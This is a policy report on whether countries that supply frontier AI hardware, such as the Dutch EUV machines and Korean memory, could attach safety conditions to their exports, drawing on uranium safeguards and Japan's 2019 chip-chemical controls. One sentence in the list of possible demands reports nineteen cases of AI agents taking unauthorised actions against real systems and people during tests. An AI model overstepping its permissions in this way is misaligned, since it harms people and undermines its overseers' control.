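# What middle powers can do about AI safety through their hold on supply chains

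## Who supplies what to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of them, but the processors that train and run these models depend on a supply chain that spans many other countries. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies make most of the memory that sits beside the processors, Japanese companies supply silicon and chemicals, and Australia and Canada mine some of the minerals. None of these five countries has a frontier lab to regulate at home. Some researchers have therefore asked whether such countries could use their position as suppliers to influence how carefully others guard against misuse, accidents and loss of human control when developing AI. The answer depends largely on which supplies each country controls and how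 long buyers would need to replace them.

### From ore to training run

An AI processor starts as quartz, which smelters reduce to silicon metal. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the supply chain and found that China makes 87% of the world's silicon metal. China's share is 79% for tungsten and about 99% for primary gallium, which is used in power and radio chips and which refiners recover as a by-product of alumina. Geology explains little of this concentration, since quartz is common worldwide and Akimitsu found that refining is more concentrated than mining for cobalt, rare earths, graphite and copper.

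Specialist firms then purify the silicon, grow it into crystals and slice the crystals into wafers. Five companies make 90% of the world's wafers, and the two largest, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese. Chip plants coat each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and Japanese firms also lead in making it. An anonymous web page, pq-cybarg's *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, puts Japan's share of high-end photoresist at about 75%, but this figure is only a rough guide.

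The next step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on the coated wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) says each machine costs more than $220 million and puts sales of the most advanced systems at around 40 a year. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute who signs only as Dylan, gives a higher figure of about 70 EUV machines a year. ASML still has one competitor, Nikon of Japan, for the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

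The American company Nvidia designs most AI processors but owns no chip plants, and it orders its processors from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC took a record 72.5% of global contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Those shares cover contract chips of every kind. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92%, but that figure comes from a 2021 source and is probably too old to rely on.

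Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel made cutting-edge logic chips as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using ASML's newest EUV machines in Oregon for high-volume production of some of its own PC processors. This is evidence that Intel can make advanced chips in the United States, but it does not yet make Intel a replacement for TSMC at the volumes Nvidia buys.

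A finished processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it to feed it data quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Samsung may have taken the lead since. The investment bank Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) on the Korean site iNews24. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share at 90%.

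Assemblers build the packaged units into servers, which go into data centres. Three companies hold 63% of the cloud market. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5% of world consumption, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). AI used only part of that electricity. The world has enough electricity, but a particular site may lack the lines and substations to deliver it. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection.

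At the end of the chain, a lab trains a model on tens of thousands of these processors, which it rents or owns. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models that Akimitsu counts as frontier, American organisations released 68, and organisations in all other countries released 17.

### Measuring how much a buyer depends on one supplier

To compare stages as different as gallium and cloud computing, Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure in competition law. It is the sum of the squares of the market shares:

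HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of supplier i as a fraction of the market. A single supplier gives 10,000, four equal suppliers give 2,500, and American authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. HBM shows how the sum works. At the end of 2025 the three makers had 57%, 22% and 21% of the market, which gives 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. The shares for mid-2026 bring the index down to about 3,900, because Samsung had gained on SK Hynix. The other stages run from about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 1,410 for cloud services to 8,100 for advanced packaging, 9,804 for gallium and 10,000 for EUV machines.

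How a supplier could hurt a buyer depends on more than concentration. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by about θ%. For gallium, θ is close to zero, so even a tenfold increase in its price would barely raise the price of a chip. Akimitsu argues that the threat with such inputs is losing the supply, and that higher prices matter little. Export licensing, which requires a government's permission to ship a controlled good, is therefore a stronger instrument here than a tax on exports.

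Trade values can also be a misleading measure of dependence. The credit insurer Atradius ranks the Netherlands only eleventh among exporters of goods needed for AI, behind several countries whose exports a buyer could replace far more easily. Sim and colleagues judge dependence by market share, switching costs and the time needed to build a replacement. A chokepoint, in this sense, is a link in the supply chain that buyers cannot replace or work around for years.

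### What five countries hold

| Country | What it supplies | Share | Main firms | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | 100% of EUV machines, per Akimitsu | ASML | None for EUV; Nikon (Japan) for DUV |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | About 83%, second quarter of 2026, per Counterpoint Research | SK Hynix, Samsung | Micron (United States), with 18% |
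| Japan | Photoresist, silicon wafers, chipmaking tools | Perhaps 75% of high-end photoresist, per pq-cybarg; the two largest of the five firms that make 90% of wafers | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, Tokyo Electron | Wafer makers in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea; American toolmakers; few for the best photoresist |
| Australia | Rare earths, lithium | Part of the roughly 10% of rare-earth processing outside China; largest miner of lithium | Lynas, Iluka | China; MP Materials (United States) for rare earths |
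| Canada | Uranium, germanium, electricity and data-centre sites | Second-largest miner of uranium; no dominant share at any stage of chipmaking | Cameco, Hydro-Québec | Kazakhstan for uranium; sites in the United States for power |

The holdings differ in kind as well as size. An American or Taiwanese chipmaker that lost access to ASML could not buy new EUV machines from anyone else. A buyer that lost its Australian supply of rare earths would go back to China, even though it may fear depending on China for other reasons. Australia and Canada are valuable mostly as alternatives to a dominant supplier, which gives them some bargaining power, but less than they would have if they controlled a chokepoint themselves.

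A table by country also obscures who owns the production. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge in November, divides the chain into 137 elements. For each element and country, it records separately whether a firm with its head office there supplies the element and whether the work takes place there. Swiss firms supply nine elements, but only one of those elements has production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while work on four takes place in Vietnam, mostly under foreign ownership. Micron, for example, is an American company with large memory plants in Taiwan and Japan.

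Liu and Turobov argue that neither link amounts to government control. A government can stop a shipment only if it has the legal power to do so and no other government can overrule it in practice. The Netherlands can refuse ASML an export licence. But the light source in ASML's machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, and the American foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, so the United States can restrict the same machines. Many governments may not know what they hold. In the 117 policy documents that Liu and Turobov reviewed, about a third of all references were to four familiar elements, such as public subsidy and data governance, and a third of the 137 elements were never mentioned.

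### Taiwan

On market share alone, Taiwan has the best position, but it is militarily vulnerable. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no treaty duty to defend Taiwan, but it is the island's main arms supplier, and Taiwanese defence planning counts on American help. If Taiwan withheld processors from American labs to win a safety concession, it would be threatening the state it relies on for survival. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes TSMC's place in the supply chain as a strategic asset for Taiwan but also warns of instability between China and Taiwan.

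TSMC itself has no such inhibition as a business. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that, after the company's results in October 2026, suppliers told the trade paper Digitimes that it had become more explicit about its bargaining power. That power belongs to a company with shareholders, and nothing suggests that TSMC intends to use it for AI safety.

### Middle powers and weaponized interdependence

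Writers on AI often call countries in this position middle powers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the term means. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how a state describes itself. The literature on AI has mostly used it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers. They replace economic advancement as the criterion with influence over how others deploy and regulate AI.

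This report uses the narrower sense of "middle power" because it better suits a question about supply chains. A middle power is an advanced economy other than the United States and China that has no frontier AI lab of its own but matters to the AI supply chain or market. France and Canada are awkward cases because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place them below the frontier on estimated computing power. Their threshold, 10²⁶ training operations, comes from a Californian law. Britain is harder to place because Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner.

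The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state could steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the modern version of this idea "weaponized interdependence". They argued that global networks grow around a few hubs, and that a state with jurisdiction over a hub can cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples was SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. Western governments had Iranian banks expelled from it in 2012. The theory best explains what a great power can do with a hub. It is far less certain that a country the size of the Netherlands can do the same, because a small country's hub usually sits inside networks that a larger one controls.

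### What a supplier might ask for

Influence over AI safety could mean quite different things. A supplier could attach any of the following demands to its goods as a supply condition, a requirement the buyer must meet to keep receiving them. They run from mild to severe:

- Outside testing before release. Independent evaluators examine a new model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the European Union puts a binding duty of this sort on model developers.
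- Incident reporting. A lab tells an authority when its model has caused serious harm or come close. The UK AI Security Institute made a disclosure of this kind in July 2026, when it recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people.
- Protection of model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A supplier could demand security standards and audits.
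- Limits on the pace of capability growth, for example a cap on the computing power of a single training run, or a compulsory interval for safety work between one generation of models and the next.
- A halt to the training of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until developers can meet some standard of proof that the next model is safe.

Testing and reporting delay a lab by some weeks and cause it some embarrassment, but a halt could put it out of business. A threat strong enough to secure outside testing may therefore be far too weak to secure a halt, so a supplier would have to judge the threat's strength against the particular demand. The supplier would also have to explain why it asks others for measures it does not require at home. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law, no doubt partly because these governments have no frontier developer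 to regulate.

### Three conditions for leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another state's or company's decision because it fears losing something you supply. From interviews with former American and Dutch officials about ASML, Dylan concluded that a middle power has it only when three conditions hold:

1. The input is hard to replace.
2. Losing it costs the buyer more than withholding it costs the supplier.
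3. The supplier can withstand retaliation, at least for as long as the dispute lasts.

An input can become easier to replace over time, and threatening to withhold it can speed this up. Sim and colleagues note that American export controls partly drove China's effort to build its own chip industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls undermine themselves by pushing the rival to innovate. A supplier that wants to keep its leverage therefore has reason to use it sparingly.

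Many apparent chokepoints look weaker when the harm to the supplier is compared with the harm to its targets. A stop to EUV deliveries would hurt every maker of advanced chips, but ASML has only a handful of customers for these machines, and Sim and colleagues think that cutting off one of its main markets could bring the company down. The damage would also spread beyond ASML. One chip-equipment firm, evidently ASML, made up about 60% of the market value of listed Dutch high-tech companies at the end of 2025, according to *Sustaining High-Tech Leadership in a Fragmenting World*, an International Monetary Fund staff paper (Budina, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2026).

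A country that threatens to withhold supplies can face retaliation in the same supply chain or in an unrelated field. The United States could block American parts for a Dutch machine, for example, and the Netherlands also relies on it in finance and defence. A supplier without those ties might carry out a threat that the Dutch could not, even if its product were less valuable.

These conditions come from a single negotiation, which was about sales to China, not AI safety. They are still a sensible test, because the buyer can ignore, outlast or answer in kind any threat that fails one of them. But they leave out how much each side cares about the outcome. A government that believed a new AI system endangered its population might accept losses that no government would accept in a trade dispute. If the buyer believed the government would accept them, it would matter less which side stood to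 lose more.

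## Uranium sold on condition of safeguards: Canada and Australia

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India described the explosion as peaceful. Over the next few years Canada rewrote its terms for selling uranium and reactors, and for about a year it withheld uranium from European allies that had not yet accepted the new terms. Australia, which was deciding whether to open large new uranium mines, adopted similar terms in 1977. The two countries' policies are the closest precedent for what a middle power might attempt with AI, because both suppliers wanted safer conduct from their customers and made it a condition of sale.

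### The terms of 1974, 1976 and 1977

In December 1974 Canada began to demand binding assurances that buyers would not use Canadian supplies to make a nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose. But a country could still use Canadian uranium in its power stations, under inspection, and build a bomb with uranium from somewhere else.

Canada's foreign minister, Don Jamieson, tightened Canada's conditions for nuclear exports in a statement to the House of Commons on 22 December 1976. The text is in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977). From then on, Canada would sign new contracts with a state without nuclear weapons only if that state had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty or had otherwise accepted international safeguards on its entire nuclear programme. Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping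 that show whether anyone has diverted civil nuclear material to weapons, and applying them to a whole programme is called full-scope safeguards. Canada would also end shipments to any such state that exploded a nuclear device. Jamieson said the government was ready to "accept the commercial consequences of being clearly ahead of other suppliers".

Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Fraser, announced his country's terms on 24 May 1977 in a statement, *Government Policy on Nuclear Safeguards* (PM Transcripts, 1977). They were stricter than Canada's in one respect, since a buyer without nuclear weapons had to belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty itself. States with nuclear weapons only had to promise not to put Australian uranium to military use and to let the IAEA inspect it.

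Fraser had the unusual advantage of setting terms before customers signed contracts, whereas Canada had to change the terms for customers who already depended on it. In another speech in the PM Transcripts collection, he put Australia's share of the Western world's known and readily available uranium at about 20%. At that point his government had not yet decided whether to allow new exports. It approved them in August 1977 and required every sales contract to conform with the safeguards policy, according to *Aust. Govt approves mining and export of vast uranium deposits*, in the newspaper archive Papers Past.

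### How a condition follows the uranium

Australia will not ship uranium without first signing a treaty with the buyer's government. *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports* (2001), from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), lists the usual terms. The buyer promises peaceful use and adequate physical security. The treaty also provides for other safeguards if IAEA inspection lapses, and for removal of the material after a breach. Under Fraser's policy, Australia reserved the right to stop supplying any country that broke its undertakings.

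The suppliers could rely on an existing agency, the IAEA, for inspections. An American official, Nosenzo (1978), reported in *Memorandum for James R. Shea* that the agency's agreement with the seven European Community members without nuclear weapons took effect on 21 February 1977 and covered 205 facilities and locations. By September 1978, detailed inspection arrangements were in force for about 145 of them, and the agency had the right to inspect the rest while negotiations continued.

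The buyer must also obtain the supplier's consent before taking certain steps that could bring the material closer to a bomb or put it beyond the supplier's reach:

- Retransfer to a third country, which might have accepted no conditions at all.
- Enrichment to 20% or more. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium. Fraser explained that 20% lies below the practical requirement for an explosive but above what most peaceful uses need, apart from some research and isotope-producing reactors.
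- Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Fraser declined to set detailed conditions for this in 1977 because an international study was under way, and simply reserved Australia's right to refuse.

The hardest part is knowing which uranium the conditions apply to. A Japanese utility might buy Australian uranium and have it converted to a gas in Canada, enriched in France and made into fuel in Japan. It might later send the spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Plants mix the uranium with material from other countries, and the atoms are indistinguishable. Governments therefore attach a label, called an obligation, to a quantity of material in their accounts. Australia calls its share "Australian obligated nuclear material".

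Two rules keep the label meaningful. Under the equivalence rule, a plant that has mixed Australian uranium with other uranium designates an equal quantity of the same quality as Australian, and it may not substitute a lower grade. Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank deposit, since a customer expects to withdraw the right sum but not the same notes. The proportionality rule covers processing and irradiation:

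obligated output = total output × (obligated input ÷ total input)

If a plant mixes 300 tonnes of Australian uranium with 700 tonnes from elsewhere, 30% of the product is Australian-obligated. If fuel made from that product later yields 200 kilograms of plutonium in a reactor, 60 kilograms are Australian-obligated too, and no one may separate them without Australia's consent. Australian uranium enriched in the United States also takes on an American obligation, and the holder must then meet both governments' conditions.

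Accounts of safeguarded material are detailed. In May 2025 the Federal Register (2025), the American government's official gazette, gave notice that 186 spent fuel assemblies would move from a Sydney research reactor to a French reprocessing plant. The notice listed 425,145.70 grams of American-obligated uranium and 4,000.63 grams of plutonium. According to the Parliament of Australia report, critics told a parliamentary committee that such figures are uncertain because nuclear accounting has margins of error that matter on an industrial scale.

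Displacement is a more serious weakness, because a nuclear-armed state that runs its power stations on imported uranium can keep its own for weapons without breaking any rule. DFAT argues that Australian material adds nothing to the quantity or quality of what a military programme draws from a mixed stream, and that the nuclear-armed states eligible to buy had stopped making fissile material for weapons. The second argument is stronger, but it depends on those states' own decision to stop, which Australia could not enforce.

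### A year without shipments to Europe

Canada stopped all uranium deliveries to the European Community in December 1976, according to a Reuters report, *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord* (1977), in The Press of New Zealand. West Germany was soon in difficulty because it had to deliver uranium to the Soviet Union for enrichment by a fixed date. Canada could not make an exception for West Germany alone, since uranium moved freely between Community members and France would not accept either the treaty or IAEA safeguards. In February 1977 officials thought a deal was close, but it took eleven more months.

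Canada and the European Community exchanged letters on 16 January 1978, a little over a year after Canada stopped shipping uranium to the Community. The letters are published in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978). The Community agreed that nobody would use Canadian material for nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosives or any other military purpose. It also accepted IAEA verification, minimum standards of physical security and binding arbitration. Most of these terms last for as long as the material exists.

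Canada won much less on reprocessing. The letters required the parties to agree the conditions in writing, but an annex then set them. Euratom, the Community's nuclear organisation, would give Canada advance notice of the quantities, the plant and the intended use, and the two would consult. Reprocessing could then go ahead in any existing or planned European plant, and Canada could not veto it. Britain could go without IAEA verification for up to eighteen months from December 1976. French power stations could not use Canadian uranium until France had its own agreement with the IAEA, but French plants could still enrich or reprocess it for other countries, provided it then left France.

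Japan conceded more. The *Protocol Amending the Agreement* (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 1978), signed on 22 August 1978, required it to get Canada's written consent before reprocessing Canadian material, enriching it beyond 20%, storing the resulting plutonium or transferring any of it abroad. Japan negotiated alone, which may be why it got tougher terms than a bloc that included France. Its main complaint had been about double labelling. Much of its Canadian uranium was enriched in American plants and so came under both countries' controls, which the Japanese said were sometimes impossible to reconcile. Reuters reported in *Canadian uranium exports to resume* (1977), in The Press, that an agreement between Canada and the United States in November 1977 had eased the problem and allowed shipments to resume. Deliveries to Japan therefore probably restarted before the protocol was ready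 to sign.

Both agreements barred either side from using their provisions to gain a commercial advantage. This is sensible, because a buyer will resist a safety condition that looks like a way to win trade concessions. Fraser was less careful in July 1977, when he said that if Europe wanted stable access to Australian uranium, it was reasonable for Australia to seek stable access to European markets, according to NZPA's *P.M. sees uranium as key to sales*.

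Canada's financial losses are hard to estimate. Reuters called Canada a big world producer but didn't give its share of European supply. A year's deliveries to Europe were at stake, though many of those sales were probably only delayed. Reactors were a larger commercial risk, since a customer who disliked Canada's terms could buy a different design from a less demanding exporter. According to Statistics Canada, in December 1973, a few months before the Indian test, Canada had announced the sale of a nuclear power station to South Korea, with an option on a second, at an estimated $250 million each.

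Australia still finds buyers on these terms. Its uranium exports in the year to June 2024 were worth A$1.19 billion and met 8.5% of the world's requirements, according to the national safeguards office, ASNO (2024). Australia now has 25 nuclear agreements covering 43 countries, according to DFAT's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement*. It has also relaxed its use of the veto. By 2001 it had given advance consent to reprocessing programmes under five agreements, including those with Euratom and Japan.

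### Common rules for suppliers

A supplier that is alone in setting conditions risks losing business to one that sets none. The main exporters of nuclear technology therefore began meeting in London in 1975, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By March 1976 Britain required assurances against explosive use and theft, and any later buyer had to give the same assurances, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1976).

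The exporters disagreed about how much of a customer's programme the rules should cover. France opposed full-scope safeguards, as American diplomats noted in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Embassy London telegram 09224*. They were working on a compromise in which the rules would cover only what the exporters had supplied and anything that came into contact with it. The same cable described consent rights as a way for reactor suppliers to exercise "effective leverage" over where buyers enriched and reprocessed their fuel.

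Canada wanted stricter rules than the suppliers' group had agreed. Jamieson had told Parliament that he regretted the group's failure to agree on full-scope safeguards, and Canada had acted alone partly to set an example. On 19 April 1977 its delegation in London proposed turning the group's guidelines into a binding declaration, with "shall" in place of "should", according to a British file, *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (1977). The other exporters did not take this up, and the guidelines are still voluntary. By the end of 1978, however, even Britain and France had told the IAEA that they would export listed nuclear items only to governments that formally ruled out any explosive use. The group did not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply until 1992, about fifteen years after Canada did.

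The group decides by consensus, which has become a serious handicap. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported in June 2026 that Russia had been vetoing additions to the control lists. SIPRI also distinguishes export controls, which have traditionally applied to all recipients for the sake of shared security, from sanctions, which are meant to change one state's behaviour. The distinction matters for any middle power thinking of imitating Canada, because Canada's terms were the same for every state without nuclear weapons, which made them easier to defend and eventually easier for other exporters to copy.

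### Why buyers gave way

Several countries mined uranium, so it was not strictly a chokepoint. A utility could eventually find another supplier, but West Germany's missed deliveries show that this could take too long. The suppliers also made similar demands, which made uranium from any one of them much harder to replace. In June 1977 Italy, one of Canada's customers, told Fraser that it looked to Australia as a reliable supplier, according to NZPA's *Italy seeks uranium*, but Fraser had published his own terms a month earlier. In spring 1978 the Community faced an embargo on American uranium under a new American law unless it agreed to discuss tighter safeguards, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium*.

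The trade-off also favoured the suppliers, mainly because most buyers had little to give up. West Germany and Italy had already renounced nuclear weapons, and their inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force during the embargo. Canada was asking them for paperwork, some delay and a say over reprocessing. France would have had to change its policy most, and it obtained special terms. The embargo is therefore good evidence that a supplier can secure a modest safety measure from a customer that broadly shares its aims, but much weaker evidence about a customer that does not.

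The United States, which protected both Canada and Australia, was the country best able to retaliate and make them back down, but it also wanted safeguards on uranium exports. Fraser consulted President Carter before announcing his policy and described it as very similar to the American and Canadian approach. Canada did have one real dispute with the United States, because its new rules also complicated American imports of Canadian uranium. The agreement of November 1977 gave Canada some control over uranium that the United States bought and resold to other countries. This was a real concession by a superpower, though the Americans gave up little.

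### India, Pakistan and the nuclear-armed states

The terms did not restrain existing nuclear arsenals. Canada's full-scope rule applied only to states without nuclear weapons. Australia's conditions for nuclear-armed states covered only the uranium it sold them, so they could go on building bombs with their own. Neither supplier tried to make American disarmament a condition of sale, and it is hard to imagine the attempt succeeding.

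The terms also failed with India, which had prompted them. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the test and ended it in 1976. India completed an unfinished Canadian-designed power reactor without Canada's help, built more of the same type and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Canada had nothing left to withhold, so it could no longer press India to accept inspections. Pakistan, which had a Canadian-supplied power reactor at Karachi, was a similar case. Canada sought a binding promise that Pakistan would never use the reactor's plutonium in an explosive, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. Pakistan refused, Canada cut off supplies, and Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself.

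Canada may still have been right to stop supplying India and Pakistan. Further supplies could have helped a weapons programme, and other customers soon stop believing a threat that a supplier never carries out. But a cut-off puts pressure on a buyer only while the buyer hopes to have the supply restored, and both countries wanted the freedom to build a bomb more than they wanted Canadian fuel.

This is the least encouraging part of the precedent for frontier AI. The United States and China already have frontier AI and see it as vital to their security, as the nuclear-armed states do with their weapons. The countries most likely to accept a safety condition on chips are those without frontier labs, where the condition would matter least.

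### How chips differ from uranium

Some of the legal terms used for uranium would also work well for chips. A supplier of chips or chipmaking machines could require consent before resale, insist that the conditions last for the life of the equipment and keep the right to stop deliveries after a breach. The conditions could also cover what the equipment produces. Under the 1978 protocol, Japan's obligations covered plutonium made from Canadian uranium. After a significant transfer of certain sensitive technology, they could also cover other Japanese plants of essentially the same type for twenty years. This is a precedent for a Dutch condition that follows a lithography machine's output into a data centre, and a chip licence could use similar terms.

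Chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium because they stay separate and can carry serial numbers, while uranium from different suppliers can be mixed together. But counting is less useful for AI. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so an inspector who can account for the material knows a good deal about whether a country could build one. An inspector who accounted for every chip would still not know whether a lab had tested its newest model or secured the weights.

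AI also lacks a good equivalent of the 20% enrichment line. California's threshold for training computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can get more ability from the same computation. Reprocessing takes a large, specialised plant, whereas a data centre can train a model one week and serve customers the next. Displacement would also be easier, because a lab could do its inspected work on processors that came with conditions and train its riskiest model on others. Unlike plutonium, a finished model's weights can be copied to another country without moving any chips.

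Canada and Australia could also rely on an existing inspectorate, the IAEA, which had opened in 1957. By the time of the embargo, it had staff, agreed methods and a treaty right to enter the relevant sites. No international body has a comparable right to enter AI labs or data centres. A group of chip suppliers would have to create such a body, or persuade the American and Chinese governments to admit outside inspectors. Otherwise it would have only the buyer's word that its conditions were being met.

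A reactor also needs regular refuelling, so a uranium supplier has repeated chances to withhold supply. Chips keep working for years after deliveries stop, so a chip supplier's hold is mostly over a lab's next expansion, and it is strongest when the lab is growing fast.

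## Japan's chip chemicals and the 2019 dispute with South Korea

A chip factory uses up chemicals every day, so their supplier, like a uranium supplier, has repeated chances to withhold them. In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each contract to sell three of these materials to South Korea. For several months it let through very little of one of them, hydrogen fluoride. A quarrel over wartime forced labour was behind the move. The dispute is the clearest case of one middle power using chip materials against another, and the trade data are good enough to show how the buyers adapted.

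### Three materials

Photoresist coats the wafer for lithography. Hydrogen fluoride removes unwanted material from the wafer, as a gas for etching or a liquid for cleaning. Fluorinated polyimide is used mainly in smartphone screens, so it matters more to display makers than to chipmakers, according to Takayama in *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*. All three were already on international control lists because they have military uses. Hydrogen fluoride, for example, is an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin.

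Japan made 90% of the world's photoresist and fluorinated polyimide in 2019 and 70% of its hydrogen fluoride, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023). South Korea's own dependence was less uniform. Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, calculated Japan's share of Korean imports for the eighteen months before and after the announcement:

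| Material | January 2018 to June 2019 | July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist (leaving out imports from Belgium) | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 10.9% |

The polyimide figures are the least reliable because customs codes group the controlled grades with ordinary plastics. Estimates of Japan's share before the dispute range from 21% to over 90%, depending on the code.

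### The quarrel behind the controls

In October and November 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered the Japanese companies Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during Japan's colonial rule. Japan objected that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims.

Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced the new licensing rules on 1 July 2019. It said that trust between the two countries was "severely undermined" and that there had been cases of inadequate export management involving South Korea, but it did not mention the court. The next day the government's spokesman, Yoshihide Suga, defended the move on grounds of national security but also complained that talks at the recent G20 summit had brought no satisfactory solutions (Associated Press, 2019).

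Japan's security argument had some substance. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019), from a Japanese centre that specialises in export controls, lists 156 unauthorised exports of sensitive goods from South Korea since 2015. It also describes about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride that South Korea re-exported to China in 2018. The Korean government had licensed that shipment, and it went to areas where Korean chipmakers had factories, which makes it less alarming. METI never published the details of its own complaint.

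Shinzo Abe, Japan's prime minister at the time, wrote in his memoirs that the tighter controls arose from the question of how to deal with a Korean government that would not seek a solution after the ruling, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*. Japan therefore probably used the controls to press South Korea over the court case, with a security problem as their legal basis.

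### Which shipments fell

Japan did not ban any of the exports, but it stopped letting exporters use bulk licences that covered many shipments. They now had to give the end user and other details for every contract and wait up to 90 days for an answer. Japan began approving photoresist in August and polyimide in September, but approved no liquid hydrogen fluoride until mid-November, according to Haggard and Kim in *Disrupting Supply Chains*. In December it allowed bulk licences for photoresist again. Younghoon Kim, whose import shares appear above, says that Japan never enforced any restrictions in practice. Japan may never have refused a licence outright, but a four-month delay also stops shipments.

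The most careful estimate of the effect comes from Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*. They compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of the same materials to other countries and of related products to South Korea. This removes changes in demand that had nothing to do with the controls. For hydrogen fluoride in the third quarter of 2019, they estimated an effect of −3.44 on the natural logarithm of exports, which converts to a percentage as follows:

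e^(−3.44) − 1 = −0.968

Exports were thus 96.8% lower than they would otherwise have been. To check whether chance could easily produce such a result, Makioka and Zhang repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time pretending that Japan had controlled a different product or destination. The real fall was well outside the usual range of results for these pretend controls. Exports were still depressed in 2021.

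They found no measurable fall in photoresist or polyimide. This is unsurprising because the controls covered only the photoresist used with EUV machines and a few grades of polyimide. CISTEC puts the controlled share at less than 1% of the total.

Samsung needed EUV photoresist for its newest production lines and bought six to ten months' worth from a supplier in Belgium. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of Korean photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold, mostly because the price per kilogram went up, which suggests a switch to the expensive EUV grades. The supplier was a joint venture between the Japanese photoresist maker JSR and the Belgian research centre Imec, so Samsung avoided the Japanese licence but still relied on a Japanese company.

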